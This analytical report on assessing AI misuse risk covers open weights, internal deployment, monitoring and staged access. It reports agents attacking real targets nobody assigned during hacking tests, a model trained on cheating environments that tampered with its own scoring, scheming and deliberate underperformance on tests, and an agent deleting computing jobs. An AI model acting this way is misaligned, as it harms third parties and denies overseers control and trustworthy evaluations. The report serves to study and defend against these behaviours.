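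A developer that relies on marginal risk should therefore report both the model's absolute score after malicious fine-tuning and the difference between that score and the score of the best model attackers can already use freely, after the same fine-tuning. A small difference is a reason to release only if the absolute score is also acceptable, or if the comparison model has already made the capability impossible to contain.

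### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, these questions became part of a public argument about American policy. Reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies published an open letter supporting open weights. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, counted 25 signatories at its launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, although they mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. By 2 August, the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

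Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about economics. The signatories argue that open weights increase competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let businesses and universities build on advanced models cheaply. They concede that the risks are "real and distinct", since a developer loses control of the weights and can't easily trace or reverse what others do to them. They still oppose a ban, for two safety reasons. The first is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The second is that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas a large community can examine an open model and improve its safeguards.

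Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a few days later in a post on Anthropic's website. He said the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists or criminals, since the ban would be unlikely to cover them. His main worry was that authoritarian governments could have more powerful AI than the United States, a risk that hardly depends on whether anyone publishes the weights. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

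Amodei agreed with much of the letter's economic case, but he rejected the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he said a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even if everything went well.

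Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open ones. These interests are a reason to look at the arguments more closely, but they don't show which side is right.

The two sides are partly talking about different threats when they discuss who benefits. The signatories' argument about defenders concerns cyberattacks, and Amodei's counterexample concerns disease. Someone who finds a software flaw with an open model can fix it and send the fix to millions of computers, sometimes within days. There is no equivalent for a new biological virus. Publishing a model could therefore help defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology, so a single verdict on openness is not much use to an assessor.

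Even in cybersecurity, the signatories' case is uncertain. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that AI currently favours attackers and may do so for some time. A fix, for example, protects only the people who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was, as in the ExploitBench tasks. But Rescorla's judgment covers AI in general, including closed models. The effect of publishing a particular model depends on which defenders would otherwise have gone without one. A small hospital abroad might not get a closed model through a vetted programme, though a large bank probably could.

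The signatories have stronger evidence for their claim about safety research. Lermen et al. and Hossain et al. could run their experiments only because companies had published model weights, and O'Brien et al. released their own filtered models so that others could study them. Without open models, outsiders would know much less about how easily retraining removes refusals.

The comparison with open-source software works less well for repairs. Users of a program want the corrected version when volunteers find a bug, but if researchers find a way to strip a model's safeguards and the developer publishes a better model, people who want to misuse the original will keep it.

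The signatories and Amodei agree that evidence from testing should guide decisions about open models, but they disagree about whether governments should require the tests. Neither side specifies which version of a model to test. A mandatory test of an open model could achieve very little if the developer were allowed to submit the version with its refusals intact; gpt-oss, for example, would then have passed the Gryphon test with a score of zero.

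## Assessing use by staff, contractors and internal agents

A company that publishes a model's weights has to assume that some people will run it without safeguards. Some people and programs inside the company may already be running models this way, often months before release and sometimes when the model is never released. These internal users are far fewer than outside users, and the company can still switch the model off. An assessor therefore has to judge who these users are, why their safeguards are off, and what else restrains them.

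### Why companies switch safeguards off for their own use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The report was written for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Internal deployment can last a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

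One reason to remove safeguards is to find out what a model can do. If a classifier blocks a request, the tester doesn't learn whether the model could have fulfilled it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tests models with some filters disabled, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains. Anthropic also gives some early-access partners models with reduced safeguards for defensive security work.

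Collecting training data is another reason to give some contractors access to a model without safeguards. Some of the contractors who rate a model's answers also do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful answers so that the developer can train the model not to give them. A classifier that blocked these conversations would keep the developer from collecting the examples it most needs for this training.

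Researchers also need models that haven't had the usual safety training. According to Stix and colleagues, companies routinely experiment with helpful-only models and base models, which are trained only to predict text. If a company builds an internal tool on a helpful-only model, everyone who uses it may get capabilities that the company withholds from the public.

Stix and colleagues also expected internal safeguards to be weaker because safeguards often make a model less useful, and because a company risks less embarrassment when a model misbehaves in front of its own staff. They acknowledged that this was speculative, since companies had published very little about internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI have since disclosed much more, mostly after something went wrong.

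Removing safeguards is justified only for particular jobs. Axios reports that Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. An engineer using one of these models to fix a billing system doesn't need help with virology. An assessor should ask which jobs require an exemption, and whether anyone without such a job has one.

### Apollo's two scenarios

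Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. In the first, people lose control of AI because a company has automated its AI research:

1. The company puts its best model to work on AI research, because researchers are its scarcest and most valuable staff.
2. The model helps to build a better one, which does more of the research, so each generation speeds up the next.
3. The work comes too fast for people to review it properly.
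4. One of the models is scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It uses its position to gain computing power and permissions, or to influence how the company trains its successors.

The first three steps could cause trouble even without the fourth, because governments can't prepare for models they don't know about. The fourth depends partly on the instrumental convergence hypothesis, the idea that more resources and continued operation help with almost any long-term goal, so capable systems with very different goals would tend to seek both. When the report came out, researchers had seen scheming only in controlled tests, and it was incompetent.

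The second danger is a hidden concentration of power. A small group, perhaps only the company's leaders, could be the only people using a system far ahead of anything public. They could use it to gain economic or political power before outsiders noticed, which might disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly. This could happen without the model scheming, and a perfectly obedient model might be more dangerous.

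Some of this is already happening. The Next Web reported that by August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. On CoBench, a test in which models diagnose problems from Anthropic's past work, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to thezvi. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

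There is less evidence that companies are hiding models far ahead of their public ones. On Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5. That is about a month of progress by thezvi's estimate, though he suspects the index understates the difference. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Still, outsiders know about Model 2 only because Anthropic disclosed it.

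### Harm that a person directs and harm that nobody asked for

An assessor needs different evidence for the power scenario, where people tell the model what to do, and the loss-of-control scenario, where the model does something nobody wanted.

An insider who directs the model draws on its unmitigated capability. If a contractor with an unfiltered helpful-only model wants help making a pathogen, the limit is what the model can do. Employees may have further options. Stix and colleagues give the example of someone who can change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and tells the model to always act in that person's interest. Someone with access to training could alter the data so that later models stay loyal to them. The sum over access routes works as before for this kind of misuse. (An employee who copies the weights out of the company belongs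 in the theft estimate.)

An agent that acts harmfully unasked needs both the capability and a tendency to use it that way. A model that could break into a hospital's network but never does so without instructions adds nothing to this risk, however well it scores on hacking tests. Anthropic's August report, as thezvi quotes it, splits the risk from misaligned behaviour into three factors:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{chance it occurs} \times \text{harm if it occurs} \times \text{share not prevented}$$

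Tendency mainly affects the first factor, capability the second, and monitoring and other controls the third. Capability also affects the other two, because an agent can't attempt what it doesn't know how to do, and a stronger agent may be harder to stop.

Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a year, one task in 5 million leads to an attempt at serious harm, and controls stop 90% of attempts. The company should expect two attempts and 0.2 successes a year. If a new version has the same capabilities but is ten times as likely to attempt serious harm, the expected number of successes rises to two a year, although a capability test would show no difference between the versions.

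thezvi calls the formula an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition but not obviously useful, because nobody knows how to measure the terms well. That is a fair criticism of any precise total. The formula is still useful for catching a particular mistake, which is to treat a high capability score as the whole risk or a well-behaved model as no risk.

An assessor can do without an estimate of a model's tendency to cause harm if the model can't do serious damage even when it tries. Anthropic partly relies on a similar argument when it says its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning that doesn't show up in their written working. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong.

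### Eleven months without biological classifiers

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's human feedback platforms lacked biological classifiers. This is the best-documented example of a company accidentally giving people a model without its filters. The roughly 50,000 people with access produced around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, the vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

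Anthropic had no logs of suspicious requests, so it searched the transcripts it had kept. It prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to check every human message for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and another 378 came from red-teaming, leaving 62.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations had potentially dual-use content. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. It noted that most conversations were short, whereas it expects meaningful help with a biological weapon to require repeated use over weeks.

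The review is decent evidence against widespread, obvious misuse, but much weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person. Each person had an average of 2,660 exchanges over the eleven months. Someone could have spread dozens of questions over many short conversations, none of which looked dangerous by itself. Finding that person would require looking at all their questions together.

A careful person could also have avoided wording that Sonnet 5 would flag. Staff could estimate how often this happened by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, although misuse might be too rare to appear in a small sample. The check covered only biology, so it provides no evidence about cyberattacks.

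Misuse is hard to rule out in the red-teaming transcripts, because red-teamers ask for dangerous material as part of their job and an attacker in that role would have had an excuse to do the same. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors.

The sample was also small. If 35 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time, assuming staff could recognise misuse. The 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams raise a similar problem, since employees are insiders as well.

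Anthropic also saw an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It raised its February rating for known biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low", although it had found no clear misuse. That is reasonable, because a rating should reflect how much could have gone wrong as well as what did.

In the August report, Anthropic made a separate change from "very low" to "low" for misalignment in high-stakes settings, because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

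### The contractors who used Mythos Preview

An outside tip led Anthropic to the contractors who were using Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights or customer data.

Anthropic responded quickly, within 90 minutes of finding out, but the people with access had it for about two weeks. That may be too short for a non-expert to get all the help they would need with a biological weapon, but it could be plenty of time to find and exploit software flaws.

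Press reports describe what is probably the same incident as the August account, since the model, the month and the involvement of a vendor all match. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them worked as a third-party contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment.

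If it was the same incident, a contractor's access had spread to people who may not have worked for any vendor. An assessor who counts only those on a list of approved users would miss these people.

### Agents that attacked targets nobody gave them

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", in which a model behaves like an employee who turns against the company. Anthropic knew of no cases in real-world use at the time, but in the summer of 2026, models under test attacked real systems.

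OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, models with reduced safeguards compromised some of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The main one was an internal-only research model. The same month, in an AISI cybersecurity test with some filters disabled, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, mostly with Mythos 5.

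In both cases, people had asked the models to solve hacking challenges, but nobody had told them to attack these targets. Anthropic's preliminary investigation into the AISI incident and three others involving Claude identified tendencies toward recklessness (a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task) and motivated reasoning. The models started out believing that their surroundings were simulated, and may have interpreted evidence of real systems in ways that let them keep believing it.

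These tests don't show how often the same models would misbehave in ordinary office work. AISI cautions that it saw only a few events, under very specific conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. Anthropic points out that hacking tests reward persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and that testers run them thousands of times.

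The rates vary greatly between settings. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, refers to three incidents that Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 runs. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, whereas AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. The figures aren't directly comparable, partly because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Casar's office also asks which models and tests the review covered, and whether Anthropic can say that there were no other incidents. An assessor therefore can't measure a model's tendency to cause harm in one setting and assume it will be the same in another.

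Training can considerably change a model's tendency to misbehave. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where it could earn a high score by cheating. In later simulations, the model attacked simulated companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring to do well on its tasks. The version from before this training misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations. Much of the difference probably came from what the model was willing to do, since the experiment didn't include hacking lessons.

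The choice of model version therefore matters more here than it does for misuse. A helpful-only model is the right one for estimating what an insider could get, but it may be a poor guide to how a different internal model acts when nobody is directing it. An assessor should estimate how the company's agents tend to act by testing the version they run on, with the same instructions, tools and permissions. If the company retrains the model, the old estimate may no longer apply, even if every capability score stays the same.

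A model's tendencies can also distort measurements of its capability. Stix and colleagues warn that a scheming model might deliberately do badly on tests of weapons knowledge to avoid extra restrictions. A low score is therefore weak evidence of inability unless the testers have also looked for deliberate underperformance.

Anthropic's pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 treats capability, tendency and the company's ability to detect harm as separate sources of reassurance. Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance against harm that would require a model to work reliably and undetected for a long time, but less against harm from a single action. Opus 4 is a weaker model than Mythos 5, and AISI described the behaviour in its test as sustained, so an assessor shouldn't apply the stronger reassurance to Mythos 5.

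In August, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating for misalignment, but it chose "low" because of uncertainty. According to The Next Web, senior people in the company had argued both ways. thezvi would have leaned towards "medium". These labels have no strict definitions, so an assessor would learn more from the number of incidents and runs and the permissions the agents had.

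Agents can also do damage by mistake. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary, describes how one of Anthropic's internal agents deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes, so an assessor who uses that definition needs a separate estimate for accidents.

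### Whether insiders are few, vetted and watched

A company could reply that this overstates the risk from insiders, because they are few compared with the public, the company or its vendors have vetted them, and it can monitor what they do. It could also extend its safeguards to internal uses that lack them. If these points hold, an assessor could estimate a much lower risk than the model's unmitigated capability would suggest.

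The small number of insiders reduces the risk. Suppose one person in a million would try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. We would expect about 100 such people among 100 million API users, but only 0.05 among 50,000 contractors. If the API safeguards let through 1% of the harm, as in the earlier example, those 100 users would do as much harm as one attacker facing no safeguards. The expected harm from contractors would be 20 times smaller, even if they used the model without filters.

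This calculation assumes that malicious people are no more likely than anyone else to become contractors. If one of the 100 took a job with a vendor to get an unfiltered model, the contractors would contribute as much as the whole API. In the actual case, few people would have had reason to try, because the fault was not public. But an attacker might have applied anyway, expecting looser controls, or discovered the missing filters after starting work.

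Vetting can make up for missing filters only if it is strict enough for the access it allows. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 plan to use vetting of outside partners as a "compensating control" when the company relaxed safeguards for them. Vetting was not strict enough at many of the vendors that supplied contractors for the feedback platforms. Employees probably go through better checks, so an assessor should estimate their risk separately.

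Vetting people does nothing about the tendencies of agents. The nearest equivalent for agents is to test a model before the company uses it widely, including for scheming, as Stix and colleagues recommend. Anthropic now holds a formal review before internal deployment, and it first limited the use of Model 2 to places with better controls. thezvi welcomed this but noted that most of the evidence for such reviews comes from earlier versions of the model, since the final one is new. The review can therefore miss a tendency that appears late in training.

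The claim that companies monitor their insiders has the weakest support. Anthropic learned about the contractors from an outside tip, and it found its three incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. In August, its monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive computing clusters. Other companies may do better or worse, but they have published less about such failures.

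Companies can improve this, and Anthropic has started to. After the July incidents, it extended its monitoring and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It also aims to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for concerning behaviour by people or models. Stix and colleagues suggest giving each group of staff only the access its work requires and having a separate internal board oversee the decisions.

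An assessor can use mitigated capability for staff whose safeguards have been shown to work. A simple check is to take a harmless test message that should trigger the classifier, send it through every internal route, and confirm that the system blocks and records it each time. The company should repeat this check whenever it changes its settings. Running it on the feedback platforms could have revealed the missing classifiers in May 2025.

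Some testers and researchers will still need models without filters. For them, the assessor should use unmitigated capability and lower only the estimated chance of misuse, based on how many people have access and how well the company vets and monitors them. If only 50 people need an exemption, giving it to 5,000 makes it about 100 times more likely that the group includes a malicious person by chance, with no added benefit.

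For agents, the assessor should ask what share of harmful actions the company can stop in time. Monitoring that reviews an agent's work a day later could interrupt sabotage that takes weeks, but it can't prevent the agent from deleting a database in a few seconds. To prevent actions that fast, the company needs to limit the agent's permissions or block such actions before they happen.

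## Deciding how much staged access lowers the risk

A company can limit which of its staff use an unfiltered model, and it can also stage access for outsiders. It gives a capable model to a few vetted users first, learns from their use, lets defenders prepare, and admits more people only when the safeguards are ready. Someone who relies on staged access can concede that the model would be dangerous without safeguards. They argue that few people will ever get it in that state, and that by the time criminals have a similar model, it will be less useful to them.

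Keeping the first group small is easy, but the value of staged access depends mostly on how much time defenders get and how they use it.

### From GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news. It published the smallest of four versions in February and larger ones in May and August, while it and outside researchers looked for misuse. They found no strong evidence of misuse, and OpenAI published the full model in November. Each stage was an open release that OpenAI couldn't undo, though it could postpone the next one. It also didn't fully control the schedule, because two researchers from Brown University published a replica of the full model in August, after training it for about $50,000.

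When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and let people use the model through an API, at first with a waiting list. The AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane called this approach "structured access" in a 2022 paper. Because users don't have the weights, the developer can limit what they do with the model and stop them from altering it. The staged releases of 2026 combine structured access with a gradual increase in the number of users.

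The fullest example of staged access is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) said that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that Anthropic didn't plan to make it generally available. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

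Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, and wanted defenders to use the model before attackers had one like it. It also wanted better filters before offering a model of this class to everyone. It planned to try them first on a weaker Opus model, where a failure would do less harm. That plan was sensible because vetted security teams have little reason to attack a filter, so a developer can't learn much from them about people who do.

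The wait for safeguards was short. On 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations to the project (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, judging that its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release".

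Only 18 days separate the two judgments. Anthropic had been working on the filters for months, and they did well in testing, so the change may have been justified. But Anthropic both set the condition for release and decided when it was met. An assessor should ask what test result would have made the company wait longer.

Separately, access to the less filtered models kept widening. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them, Specialized Access.

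The US government also became involved in deciding who gets a model and when. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework to give the government top models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. The withdrawal is good evidence that a developer can quickly cut off access to a hosted model, even after a public launch.

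### What defenders found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

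Fixing flaws in open-source software has been much slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and sent the findings to their maintainers, after outside security firms had checked many of the reports. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, archives the May figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
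| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog roughly tripled even though the share of patched flaws doubled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and patched about three. At that patching rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

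These figures make the backlog look somewhat worse than it is. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and the total includes minor flaws. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms.

Another backlog forms before the reports go out. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 94% of those. The security company VulnCheck found 18 cases in which somebody had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Those patches help the projects' users, but they also show that other people can find the same flaws, and some of those people will be attackers.

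The main shortage is of people to fix vulnerabilities. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own software did better. Business customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, which Anthropic says was largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. So staged access helps most where the early users own the code and can pay someone to fix it.

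Six months after Mythos Preview, defenders were still under heavy strain. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a run of critical disclosures that people called "Black October". Lambert sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs. But he expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

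### What staging leaves alone

Staged access limits who can use a model and when, but it leaves the weights unchanged, and they could be stolen before wider release. A thief who took Mythos Preview's weights in April would have had the model when defenders had fixed the fewest flaws.

A model with few users may still have many copies. Glasswing partners could use the model through Anthropic's API or through cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A model with 50 customers may therefore need protection in nearly as many data centres as one with millions.

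Staged access also does not restrain people inside the company. The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission did so in the same month Anthropic restricted it to partners.

In the earlier example, a delay by itself would lower the risk only slightly. The closed model carried 1 unit of expected harm from API misuse and 5 from theft. Suppose those totals cover three years, with the risk spread evenly, and staged access keeps the public out for the first three months. If the vetted partners don't misuse the model, expected harm from API misuse falls by a twelfth, to 0.92. Expected harm from theft stays at 5, so the total falls from 6 to 5.92.

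Now suppose the partners use those three months to fix enough flaws to reduce the possible harm by 30% from then on. The API term becomes 0.64 and the theft term 3.63, for a total of about 4.3. Almost all of the improvement comes from the repairs, because they reduce what anyone can do with the model, including a thief. An assessor who gives credit for staging should ask for evidence of repairs, since a list of approved users supports only the much smaller reduction.

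### How long defenders have before open models catch up

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner makes the best-known argument for using this time well. She starts from the common view in AI safety that dangerous capabilities must not spread, because advanced models could help terrorists attack infrastructure or release new bioweapons. She thinks stopping the spread is unrealistic because the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. Preventing it would require increasingly authoritarian controls.

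Helen Toner's alternative is to make the most of "adaptation buffers". Her interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast defines these as the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more work of this kind to complement restrictions on what models can do.

Open-weight models usually trail closed ones, so a buffer exists even if a company doesn't stage access. Staging gives some defenders a chance to work with the stronger model during that buffer. How much this helps depends on how soon an open model catches up.

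In general ability, the best open model is about three months behind public closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a public closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

Defenders had less time than the 93-day lag suggests. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. The lag has since grown because no better open model has appeared. An assessor estimating a buffer should use the lag at release, since anyone could run the model from that day. For the major open models that Raschka highlights, the lag at release ranged from about two to six months.

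The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October, Lee and Barry (2026) compared models on an index that combines cyber benchmarks. The best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The lower figure comes from short tasks that test particular skills, and the higher one from simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't tune its setup to get the most out of them.

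The next gap may not be as long as these figures suggest. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3, was still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. But Epoch AI made its estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the gap may have narrowed since.

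Public access can also shorten the lag. Distillers need access to a model to collect its answers, so restricting Mythos Preview to partners probably slowed them down. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that sends suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, and this should preserve some of that delay after the public launch.

Open-weight developers can also stage their releases, though only once. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious bug found by Mythos Preview. The delay could have helped them patch flaws they already knew about, but it was too short for a new search of the world's software.

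### A six-month timeline

Suppose partners get a model in month 0, the public gets a filtered version in month 3, and comparable open weights appear in month 6, three months after the public release.

| Time | Who gains access | What defenders should have finished |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Vetted partners, with few or no cyber filters | A list of the most important systems and who can repair them |
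| Month 3 | The public, with filters | Reports on the worst flaws, and fixes for the systems most exposed to attack |
| Month 6 | Anyone, with no effective safeguards | Fixes installed on users' machines, and other protection for systems that nobody can patch |

The deadline for finding a flaw comes well before month 6. Suppose an update takes 30 days to reach most users, and a maintainer needs the average two weeks to write the fix. For users to have it by day 180, the maintainer must get the report by day 136:

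$$180 - 30 - 14 = 136$$

Under the usual convention, though, a maintainer gets up to 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. If the maintainer uses all 90, the report has to arrive by day 60, a month before the public gets the filtered model, so defenders outside the partner group couldn't have used that model to find the flaw.

The capacity to write patches is an even tighter limit. Open-source maintainers produced about three patches a day between May and November. At that rate, they could write roughly 490 in the first 150 days, leaving 30 days for users to install them. Anthropic's confirmed findings alone number about 6,000. Defenders would have to choose which flaws to fix, so ranking them by severity would be almost as important as finding them.

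Publishing a security fix can increase the risk to users who haven't installed it yet. Firefox's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix before users receive the corrected browser. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes, and the model built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the number of Firefox users at over 200 million. By month 6, therefore, defenders need to have shortened the time between a fix being published and users installing it.

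Anthropic advises organisations to use safer default settings, require more than a password to log in, and keep detailed logs. These measures won't stop every attack, but they can limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet, and organisations can start on them without access to a restricted model.

The dates in the timeline could easily move. The open model arrives around the start of month 5 if it trails the public release by 64 days, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, or in month 9 or 10 if it trails by six or seven months. An assessor should check that the defensive plan still works with the early date, since nobody can ask an open-weight developer in another country to wait.

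Extending the partner stage also gives ordinary organisations, such as a small hospital or a volunteer software project, less time to prepare. If the open model will arrive in month 6 anyway, postponing the public version from month 3 to month 5 cuts their time to use it from three months to one, while partners still have six. The delay would also keep API misusers away for longer. Still, it may be better to admit more defenders during the first stage, as Anthropic did in June.

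The timeline can be checked against one real case. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic describes as comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview in most cases. For general ability, the Glasswing partners therefore had at most seven months before anyone could download a similar model. By that time, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The cyber gap may well be longer, since the index doesn't measure hacking alone, but judging by the patching figures, a few extra months probably wouldn't be enough without many more people to do the repairs.

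### Why biology may allow less

The same six months would probably achieve less against biological weapons, since protecting people against a virus takes longer than sending out a software fix. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the United Kingdom authorised the first fully tested vaccine nearly 11 months later. That was exceptionally fast, and the developers knew which virus they were working against, whereas during an adaptation buffer nobody knows which pathogen an attacker might choose.

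Some general defences could be ready sooner. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and governments can buy protective masks or monitor sewage for unfamiliar pathogens. But screening leaves a gap if even one supplier doesn't do it, and new monitoring or stockpiles need budgets and factories. Six months might be enough to expand an existing programme, but is unlikely to be enough to build a new one.

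The length of the buffer is also less certain for biology. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

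For biology, an assessor should lower the harm estimate only for defences that will be working before a comparable open-weight model appears. For example, a developer that plans to use that time to set up DNA screening should be able to name the suppliers that will take part and the date they will start.

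## Choosing which capability figure to report for each decision

Patching software or screening DNA orders reduces harm however someone gets access to the model. Most other safeguards work on only some access routes, so different decisions about the same model can need different capability figures. A developer faces up to four such decisions, roughly in the order below. The governing figure is the one that should be able to change the decision, although a good risk assessment will usually include figures both with and without safeguards.

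| Decision | Figure that governs | Evidence that should accompany it | Sign of the wrong figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | Unmitigated | Helpful-only scores, and a chance of theft for each class of attacker | The company cites its API filters as a reason for weaker security |
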